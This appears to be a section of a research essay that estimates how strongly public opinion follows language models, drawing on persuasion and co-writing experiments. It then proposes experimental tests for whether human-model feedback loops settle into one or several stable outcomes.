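A developer can measure the value of a by retraining a model on chosen data, but nobody can run the same test on a public. Estimates of reliance b must therefore come from experiments in which people talk to a model, usually once, and then answer a survey. These experiments measure how far people's views move, but not how many people encounter the model's view during a round, and they rarely measure how much of the movement lasts until developers collect the next round's data.

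### From an experiment to a value of b

In the example loop, the public moves a fraction b of the way towards the model's position in each round. An estimate therefore needs three factors:

b = (shift ÷ initial distance to the model) × share of people exposed × share of the shift that lasts

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured both sides of a conversation, so their numbers for the first factor are unusually good. They recruited 266 adults in the United States and asked each for an opinion on one of 50 controversial topics. GPT-4o then argued the opposite side for at least ten minutes, except with a control group, who read a fixed opposing statement instead. On a five-point scale, the 84 people who debated the standard chatbot began 3.46 points away from it on average and ended 1.71 points away.

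The paper concludes that people's opinions barely changed. The average change was 0.87 points, only 0.12 more than in the control group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Dividing 0.12 by 3.46 would make the first factor about 0.035. But these figures measure only the size of each change, not its direction, so someone who moved towards the chatbot's position counts the same as someone who moved away from it.

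The gap between the two sides is more informative. It narrowed by 1.75 points, and the chatbot's position moved by only 1.19 points on average, so people must have moved at least 0.56 points towards it. The published estimates imply that the gap did not narrow in the control group. The first factor is therefore at least 0.56/3.46, or 0.16.

Suppose half the public has such a conversation during a round and 14% of the shift lasts, the share that still remained after about ten months in a larger study described below. Then b is 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.01.

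The chatbot moved about a third of the way towards its user, at most about twice as far as the user moved towards it. This shift ends with the conversation unless the developer trains on the transcript. It weakens the chatbot's influence because the chatbot's position keeps approaching the user's, but an estimate based on the initial distance already includes that effect. A personalised chatbot, which had information about its user's background and opinions, moved even further (1.48 points). The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.12 for its users, so the study doesn't show that personalisation made the chatbot more persuasive.

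### What the large persuasion studies add

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o, without special training, shifted opinions by nearly 12 points relative to a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Personalisation added less than half a point.

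*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first two experiments, the AI models shifted participants' attitudes to policies by 13.9 points on average. The strongest human group, debaters who had practised against the AI, shifted them by 9.7 points.

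Converting such shifts into b also requires the initial distance. Among people who later answered a follow-up survey, the immediate shift was 12.9 points. If the average participant began at 50 and the model argued for 100, that would be 26% of the distance. Attitudes to candidates move much less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on experiments by Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, reports a shift of 2 to 3 points on a scale of the same length, which it notes is more than the average effect of political advertising. From the same starting point, that is 4% to 6% of the distance.

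The example loop, however, uses the share of people on each side, which can change by a different amount than average agreement. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 covers less than a fifth of the distance to 100 but has changed sides. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI model. Some of them might have switched without the conversation, but the immediate b for shares could still be considerably larger than 0.26.

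Other features of these studies probably make them overestimate everyday influence. The models were instructed to persuade, and in the election experiments participants knew that the AI would try to, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. But chatbots can influence people without such instructions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced social and political opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change US defence spending, and those who used a chatbot framed around particular values made significantly different choices from those who used a neutral one.

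### How much of the shift lasts

A few studies followed up with their participants. One of them, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), compared a chatbot that argued for immigration with a video of a human advocate. Among its 5,198 participants, the two had nearly the same effect both at first and after five weeks.

| Experiment | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect left |
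|---|---|---|
| Immigration, in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* | 5 weeks | 57% |
| UK political issues, 2025, by Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Election candidates, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | 1 month | about a third |
| UK policies, 2026, by Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

An effect that lost 60% of its size every month would be practically zero after ten months. Unless the studies differ for some other reason, part of the effect fades quickly and the rest much more slowly. The last row is the most relevant if a round takes about a year, but its estimate is imprecise. The remaining effect was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so the true share remaining could be from about 3% to 26%.

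People may also talk to a model about the same question many times. With the 0.16 from Jiang and colleagues and a lasting share of 14%, each conversation would permanently close about 2.2% of the distance. Ten conversations in a round would close about 20% if each had the same proportional effect, but later ones could easily do less because they repeat familiar arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the effect of repeated conversations and list it as an open question. Whether b is closer to 0.02 or 0.2 depends heavily on that effect.

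### Wording moves more than opinion

The next model learns from what people write, which can change without their opinions changing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both writing and opinions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups used a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. Its suggestions favoured social media for one group and opposed it for the other.

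In the later survey, 45% of people who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone. About 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported its assigned side. If we take 86% as the model's position, people moved 10 of the 51 points between 35% and 86%, which gives a first factor of about 0.2. The same calculation for the posts, using independent judges' ratings of each sentence, gives about 0.3.

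The effect on wording is larger partly because the posts contained suggestions people had accepted. People who wrote quickly were influenced more, but even those who spent four to six minutes wrote posts that agreed noticeably more with the assistant.

A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found a similar change in attitudes among 2,582 people writing about societal issues. The assistant had a stronger effect than the same suggestions shown as static text, and warning people about its bias did not reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the AI on a five-point scale, including people who accepted none of its suggestions. The largest possible starting gap on that scale is four points, so the first factor must be more than 0.1.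 These two studies surveyed people soon after they wrote, so they did not measure lasting values.

More extensive help can change the argument itself. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, with or without access to a model. Essays that took a neutral position were nearly 70% more common among people who let the model write much of the text. Participants chose how much to use the model, so this difference may partly reflect who chose to use it heavily. In a separate test on essays from 2021, models changed the meaning significantly even when asked only to correct grammar.

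A shift towards neutral essays would not amplify a majority. In the example loop, it would act like an evenly split anchor on the model's side. But a text in a training corpus stays as written even if its author later returns to an earlier view. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite an analysis which found that models had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a large machine learning conference in 2026. If those reviews wholly reflected the models' criteria, b for that collection of texts would be about 0.2, even if no reviewer had changed their mind.

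*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so we shouldn't use a value of b estimated from surveys to predict behaviour. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, people who talked to an AI model gave 21 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to charity than people in the control group. Given another bonus about four and a half months later, they no longer gave detectably more. None of these numbers measures a change in the deeper commitments from which people derive their opinions.

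### What shape the response has

The example loop assumes that people adjust in proportion to the difference between their position and the model's, so their new position is a weighted average of the two. This holds on average when everyone who gets an answer they disagree with adopts it with the same probability b. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured such a probability in a simple task. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% where it agreed. People are probably less willing to change their values than their judgement of a set of faces, so 0.33 is at most a rough upper guide to b for immediate changes.

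Proportional adjustment also predicts that people who start further from the model move more. The election experiments fit this, since chatbots persuaded a candidate's opponents more than they mobilised supporters. In the 2026 study, the AI models' advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started relatively opposed to a policy and 3.7 among those who started relatively favourable, although the second group had less room to move. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, is also consistent with the prediction. Writing assistants show the opposite pattern in one respect, because Jakesch and colleagues' participants accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their view.

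Several attractors become more likely if people copy a majority more than proportionally. If they treat a model that favours A in 69% of its answers as if it favoured A in 83%, the sharpening exponent on the human side is 2. This multiplies the model's own exponent, so a model with a = 1 would have the same effect as one with a = 2. A *critical mass* is a more extreme case, in which almost nobody responds until support passes some level, and then many people change at once.

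The persuasion and writing experiments can't reveal either pattern because each model argued for one side throughout. To test for them, researchers would have to give different groups models that favour A in, say, 55%, 70% and 90% of their answers and compare how far each group moves. The closest evidence involving AI concerns the number of factual claims in a conversation. Models averaged about 12 claims when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, and about 37 without the limit. The first 12 claims came with a shift of nearly 10 points, and the next 25 with only about 4 more. This looks like diminishing returns, with no sign of a critical mass, but the amount of argument for one side could have a different effect from the share of answers that favour it.

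Evidence that people respond more than proportionally comes from research that did not involve AI, such as Bisin, Moro and Topa's fitted model of teenage smoking. It is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that the public adjusts proportionally to an AI model's values. The feedback could still have two stable outcomes, because the AI model can amplify shifts in public values.

### Varied thresholds, outside sources and backlash

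Differences between people can flatten a steep response. Suppose that each person sides with A once the model's share for A passes a personal threshold. If everyone's threshold is 50%, the public switches all at once. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the response is proportional, so 60% of people side with A when the model favours it in 60% of its answers. If thresholds are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, the response has a slope of 2 within that range. The steepness depends on how many people have thresholds close to the model's current share, so variety does little to flatten the response if most people still switch near the same point.

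Differences in reliance across the public also affect how many attractors the loop has. In the example loop with a = 2 and an evenly split anchor, a public with b = 0.2 needs an anchor weight of at least 1/6 to have one attractor. Suppose instead that half the public has b = 0.4 and the other half ignores the model and isn't influenced by the first half. Average reliance is still 0.2, but any positive anchor weight is enough, because the people who ignore the model settle at the anchor and stabilize the model's training data.

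This protection depends on both halves contributing equally to that data. If the heavy users write all the new text, the required weight rises to 29%. Multiplying by the share of people exposed, as the formula for b does, is therefore only an approximation. Abdulhai and colleagues put weekly users of language models at over a billion, but the loop depends on how many of them discuss a given question with a model and how much of the training text they write.

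Independent experience, by contrast, raises k. Someone who has cared for a dying relative, for example, has learned about end-of-life decisions directly rather than from a model. Conversations with friends and newspaper articles may not be independent, because the friend may have got the view from a model and the article may have been drafted with one. The follow-up surveys can't separate these influences. If a shift fades because people return to their old opinion, b is small, but if it fades because outside experience pulls everyone towards the same position, k is also large.

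People might also react against a model, which would make b negative. A mild reaction would stabilise the loop. With b = −0.2 and a = 2, the slope at an even split is 0.8 before the anchor reduces it further, so a narrow majority shrinks. A strong reaction to a model that greatly exaggerates majorities would overshoot the even split. With b = −0.3, a = 10 and k = 0.05, the slope is about −1.6, and public support for A ends up alternating between roughly 45% and 55%.

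Delay makes oscillation easier. Suppose b is −0.2 and a is 2, but the model closes only a fifth of the gap to its new target each round. The public then moves away from a model that reflects older opinion, and the model later follows the public. With an anchor of k = 0.05, support for A swings around 50% with a period of about 28 rounds, and the swings shrink by less than 1% per round, whereas without an anchor they would grow.

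The evidence so far suggests that perceived political bias weakens a model's influence rather than reversing it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model trying to correct misconceptions about economics in three exchanges was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This means b is smaller but still positive. A group that distrusts a model's developer could still react against the model while everyone else moves towards it, and the average would hide this.

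### The anchor weight needed for one attractor

The table combines reliance with the sharpening exponent, using the threshold formula derived earlier for an evenly split anchor. The loop has one attractor if the anchor weight is above the threshold in the third column. The last column gives the kind of value for which each row seems most plausible.

| Reliance b | Exponent a | Anchor weight needed | Where the evidence comes closest |
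|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 2% | Settled political values |
| 0.05 | 3 | 9% | New questions, with occasional use |
| 0.2 | 2 | 17% | Style, or new questions with frequent use |
| 0.2 | 4 | 38% | Style, if models strongly exaggerate common wording |

For settled political values, the election experiments support the first row. If chatbots close about 5% of the distance and a third of that lasts, b is just under 0.02 even when everyone has such a conversation. The follow-up came after only a month, so b over a year could be lower. For attitudes to particular policies, b lies between the first two rows. The remaining effect was 1.9 points, which gives a b of about 0.04 if we assume a distance of 50 points.

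There is less direct evidence on new questions, where few people have a firm opinion. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes experiments with biased chatbots on obscure political issues, but they involved only 299 people. The immediate factor of 0.2 from Jakesch and colleagues is probably a better guide, because they chose social media as a topic on which views are not too entrenched. If 14% to 40% of that shift lasts, b is 0.03 to 0.08, close to the second row. People without an earlier opinion to return to might retain more of the shift, which would move new questions towards the third row, but none of these experiments tested that.

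For style, the third row has the best support, because models already write a substantial share of some kinds of text and that text lasts. The fourth row would also require a strong exponent. A strong exponent is more plausible for style than for values because raters prefer familiar wording, but nobody has measured both numbers for the same population.

The uncertainty is wide even for attitudes to policies, where the data are best. The 95% interval for the lasting effect on these attitudes corresponds to a b between 0.008 and 0.066. With an exponent between 2 and 4, the required anchor weight is between about 1% and 17%. With an exponent of 1, any positive anchor weight would be enough. These ranges leave out uncertainty about exposure, repeated use and whether people behave the same way outside a paid survey.

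The loop can also have more than one stable outcome when b is low. People who rarely change their political values in response to a model may rarely change them in response to experience either, so k could be just as small. With b = 0.02, a = 2 and k = 0.01, the example loop still has two attractors, at 0.21 and 0.79. But a narrow majority would take about 71 rounds to double its lead, so the effect of the starting point on such values might not show for many generations of models.

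## Testing a running loop for several attractors

The estimates of reliance and sharpening are too rough to show whether a real loop is above or below the threshold for a second attractor. Someone who can intervene in a running loop does not need these estimates, because they can observe how the loop responds.

### Four tests

One test is to run identical copies of the loop from different starting profiles. If the starting profiles cover the whole range and every copy settles at the same profile, the loop has one attractor. If the copies gather at two or more separate profiles, it has several. On a neutral line, the end points would be spread as continuously as the starting profiles.

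A second test is to *push and release* a settled loop. The effect of a small push fades near an attractor but lasts on a neutral line. If the effects of small pushes fade but the effect of a large one lasts, the loop has at least two attractors.

A *sweep* moves one parameter slowly up and then back. Different profiles at the same setting on the way up and the way down suggest hysteresis, but a slow loop with one attractor can produce the same difference. Suppose a = 1 and k = 0.05, and the anchor's share for A rises from 0 to 1 by one percentage point per round and then falls at the same speed. As the anchor passes 0.5, the public's share for A is about 0.32 on the way up and 0.67 on the way down, only because the public lags behind the anchor. At a tenth of the speed, the difference shrinks to about 4 percentage points, whereas with true hysteresis a difference would remain however slow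 the sweep.

The last test measures recovery speed. If a disturbance falls from 10 points to 8 in one round, the slope of the loop is about 8/10, or 0.8. The disturbance should then be 6.4 points after two rounds and halve about every three rounds. Recovery slows near a bifurcation because the slope there approaches 1. In the example loop with k = 0.05, the slope at the A attractor is 0.82 when the anchor is evenly split, 0.88 when the anchor's share for A is 0.30, and 0.93 when it is 0.20. Small disturbances then take about four, five and nine rounds to halve. The attractor disappears when the anchor's share for A is 0.15.

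Slow recovery does not prove that a bifurcation is near, since a loop with a = 1 and k = 0.01 recovers slowly at every setting of the anchor. A bifurcation can also be near when recovery is fast. With s = 0.6, a second attractor appears as k falls from 0.10 to 0.09, but the slope at the public's current attractor stays between 0.81 and 0.82.

One round is also too short. Suppose that b and r are both 0.2, there is no anchor, and a campaign shifts the public by 10 points but leaves the model unchanged. The shift falls to 8 points after one round, just as it would with a slope of 0.8, because the model still holds the old values. It then falls to 6.8 and 6.1 and levels off at 5, because this loop has a neutral line. Sampling error adds to the problem. If researchers survey 1,000 people exposed to the campaign and 1,000 who were not in each round, and opinion is split almost evenly, the 95%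 margin of error on a slope of 0.8 is nearly ±0.6.

### Why a loss of diversity doesn't settle the question

Convergence, homogenisation and falling diversity can happen in any kind of loop, so the main error to avoid is treating them as evidence of several attractors. In the table, the first society starts with 60% for A and a model that always favours A, and the second starts with 40% for A and a model that always favours B. The push shifts the public and the model together. Reliance is 0.2 and the refresh rate is 0.05.

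| Loop | First society settles at | Second society settles at | First society after a push of 0.10 against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attractor (a = 1, k = 0.05, s = 0.9) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Neutral line (a = 1, k = 0) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Two attractors (a = 2, k = 0.05, s = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

In the first society, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree falls from 48% to between 15% and 21% in all three loops. An observer who saw only that society could not tell the loops apart. With the second society, the observer can distinguish the first loop from the other two, and with the push, the neutral line from the two attractors.

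This problem affects both empirical studies that Qiu and colleagues offer alongside their theorem. Their simulation had 100 agents, all run by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each agent had a written belief about a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model, which the agents treated as an expert, read all their beliefs and sent back a combined statement. The agents then revised their beliefs. GPT-4.1 scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

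After 200 rounds, the groups had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four questions the researchers tried. On the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, the agents began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended near 0.9. But different outcomes on different questions don't show that any one loop has two attractors. If the language model leans one way on each question, each loop could have a single attractor, near 0.1 for some questions and near 0.9 for others.

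Qiu and colleagues report that convergence on an extreme was robust, holding in eight runs and with different initial beliefs. However, evidence for two attractors would be the same question ending near 0.1 from some initial beliefs and near 0.9 from others. The simulation also included no humans, no retraining and no new outside evidence, and instructions fixed how much the agents trusted the expert.

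Their other study used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models on a third-party website. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main diversity score is 1 if the concepts in a set are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

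On three dates, the website switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues looked for a sudden bend in the diversity trend at each switch, reasoning that most other influences change smoothly. The trend for value-laden concepts bent downwards all three times. In a summary for general readers, they describe these bends as noticeable drops in variety, but a change in the trend does not show that diversity fell on that date.

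Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. At the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six diversity measures showed no significant change, and the estimate for one of those four was an increase. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were significant.

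The bends could have several other causes. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference in value-laden concepts. News events may have changed what people discussed. The hardest explanation to exclude is that differences in a new version's abilities, style or refusals changed what people typed, even if the version had learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage.

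The WildChat analysis has humans in the loop but is none of the four tests. A version switch is like one step of a sweep, but nobody switched the website back to see whether diversity recovered. The rises in diversity are not evidence against there being several attractors. For example, if 95% of a public held A and support then settled at the attractor of 0.882, the chance that two people disagree would rise from about 10% to 21%.

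### One pass through people

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an AI system on people better than usage data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed a bias from people to a machine and on to new people. Fifty participants first did the face-judging task described earlier without any help. Exactly half the sets of faces were sadder on average, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

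A new group then gave their own answer to each set before they saw the classifier's. They began with almost no bias but answered "more sad" 61% of the time in the last block of trials. When people took the classifier's place, the new group's answers did not change significantly. Participants also learned less bias from the classifier when the researchers presented it as a person.

This experiment has humans in the loop but covers only one round from one start. It gives roughly one point on the loop map, with 53% going in and 61% coming out. The point lies above the diagonal, which fits both a loop with several attractors and a loop with a single attractor on the sad side. To look for a second attractor, the researchers would also need to start from a group with a slight bias towards "more happy", retrain the classifier on each changed group, and repeat the process.

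If the classifier had no lean, its sharpening of 53% into 65% implies an exponent of about 5. But when Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a bias of three percentage points added, it merely reproduced the bias, whereas training on random labels with the same bias made it answer "more sad" every time. The exponent may be much larger on questions where the model finds little consistency in people's answers, so a value measured on one question may not apply to another.

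Later experiments confirm that biased advice can amplify people's biases, though they did not close the loop. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes increased participants' existing bias. Those that contradicted the stereotypes removed or reversed it, but participants were less likely to follow them. In a full loop, this imbalance would act as a lean on the human side, and a strong enough lean leaves only one attractor.

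*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) comes closest to a push-and-release test with people. Across three experiments, 616 participants classified tissue samples for a fictional disease. Most had help from a biased AI system for 60 samples, and everyone then classified 25 more alone. The AI system's bias partly carried over into the unassisted answers, and a warning about AI errors reduced this effect. Twenty-five samples are too few to distinguish slow recovery from a permanent effect. The AI system also never learned from the participants.

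### Groups of language models

The clearest tests so far use only language models, because researchers can restart a group of them as often as they like. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents meet in random pairs and each choose a letter from a list of ten. Agents gained points when their letters matched, lost points when they didn't, and remembered only their last five meetings. Every group came to agree on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds, but the winning letter varied between runs, of which there were up to 40 per language model.

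Ashery and colleagues then tested different starts by using a list of two letters and starting groups in full agreement on one or the other. Once the groups had settled, they added agents who always chose the other letter. The share of such agents needed to overturn the group's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. They cite a threshold of 25% in similar experiments with people. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the weaker letter without any push, so they had only one attractor. The added agents never left, so this part of the experiment tested a push without a release.

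In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models' training data may have included this game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the agents could not converge without adapting to the choices they encountered. Either way, it is unsurprising that several conventions can last, because the points system rewards agreement on any letter, whereas people who ask a model about end-of-life care don't lose points for disagreeing with it.

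Even a thousand runs can miss an attractor if they all start in the basin of another. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four language models choose between two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, every group that reached agreement from a fresh start chose the same word. Yet in many of these cases, agreement on the other word was also stable.

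In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) carried out three of the four tests on opinions about public issues. In each group of 50 agents, they repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the others' opinions and asked it to choose between two positions. The agents had no memory and did not learn. For each pair of positions in the main experiments, the researchers ran 25 groups from each of seven initial splits of opinion.

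With the model Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" moved to self-identification. Nearly all groups that started with 90% for biological sex classification kept it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, every group moved to renewable energy. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had only one attractor even on the gender question.

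De Marzo and colleagues then took groups that had settled on a position and added agents who never changed their opinion. On the gender question, 35 of these agents moved a group of 50 to a new position, where it stayed after they left. On energy, a group returned to its original position even after 225 agents had pushed it. In another test on the gender question, they changed the number and side of the fixed agents step by step and then reversed the steps, and the group followed a different path on the way back.

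The sweep is the weakest of the three results. The group had 50 steps to adjust to each setting. If each step updates one agent, as in the general description, each agent had about one turn per setting, so some of the difference could be lag. The results from different starts and from the push still make two attractors likely.

The agents' choices fitted the S-shaped curve that Brock and Durlauf used for social pressure. From this curve, De Marzo and colleagues calculated that more than 60% of 100 opinion pairs could have two lasting outcomes for Gemma, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for a ChatGPT model. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that whether there are two lasting outcomes depends on the topic. In a sweep with Mistral agents, the area between the two paths was zero for a plausible claim, 0.159 for a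 borderline one and 0.248 for an implausible one.

These experiments show that the tests work and that one group of agents can have one attractor on some questions and two on others. But they measure conformity between copies of a model, and nobody retrained the models. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also cites assessments that such agents are inconsistent and biased in social simulations, so they are unreliable substitutes for people.

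### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies combines people, models retrained on data from those people, and more than one starting point. A feasible experiment could use 16 groups of 200 people, with no contact between groups. Participants would discuss unfamiliar questions, such as whether an imaginary town should assign scarce clinic places by need or by lottery, because people's settled political values would probably change too little during an experiment of practical length.

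Each group would have its own copy of a small open model. After every round, the researchers would retrain that copy on the group's latest answers, starting from the same base model. Each group's first copy would favour either need or lottery, with eight groups for each. Everyone would also receive the same balanced information in each round, as an anchor.

Two sets of control groups would help explain the result. In one, the model would never learn from the participants, which would show the effect of one-way influence. In the other, participants would read each other's answers with no model involved, which would show the effect of ordinary conformity.

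The experiment must last long enough to distinguish slow convergence from separate attractors. The table shows the gap between groups that start at 10% and 90% in two versions of the example loop, one on each side of the threshold. Both versions use a = 2, b = 0.2 and an evenly split anchor.

| Round | Gap with one attractor (k = 0.20) | Gap with two attractors (k = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 points | 80 points |
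| 5 | 41 | 52 |
| 10 | 28 | 42 |
| 20 | 16 | 34 |
| Long run | 0 | 25 |

At round 10, the gap is large and still shrinking whether the loop has one attractor or two, so stopping there could easily lead to the wrong answer. By round 20, the gap shrinks by about 5% per round with one attractor but by only about 1.5% with two. Sampling error would add about ±3.5 points of uncertainty to the gap, and any real differences between groups with the same start would add more. Twenty weekly rounds would take about five months. If the anchor were much weaker, at k = 0.05, the gap would stay near 76 points and ten rounds would probably be enough.

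A reversal phase would then distinguish two attractors from a neutral line. In some groups, the researchers would make the model favour the opposite option until most participants had changed sides, then resume normal retraining. In others, they would stop the reversal after a shift of a few points. The small shift would fade and the large one would last only if there were two attractors. How quickly the small shift faded would also give the slope of the loop. The researchers could add a sweep by slowly increasing and then reducing the amount of balanced information.

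Finding two attractors would show that such a loop can have them under these conditions. Participants would have little at stake in an imaginary town, so the result would not show that deeply held values behave the same way.

Usage data from one society cannot replace this experiment, however large the dataset, because they record only one path from one starting point. Two loop maps can agree at every profile the society has passed through and differ everywhere else. If support for A has risen from 60% to 88%, the data don't show what would have happened if it had started at 40%. Comparing countries adds other starting points, but countries differ in their outside conditions, so each could be at the only attractor of its own loop.

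Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run randomised trials on their users, or that independent researchers could alter chatbot answers through a browser extension. Such trials would give much better estimates of reliance. But the people in both arms are still part of one loop if they talk to each other and help train the same next model.
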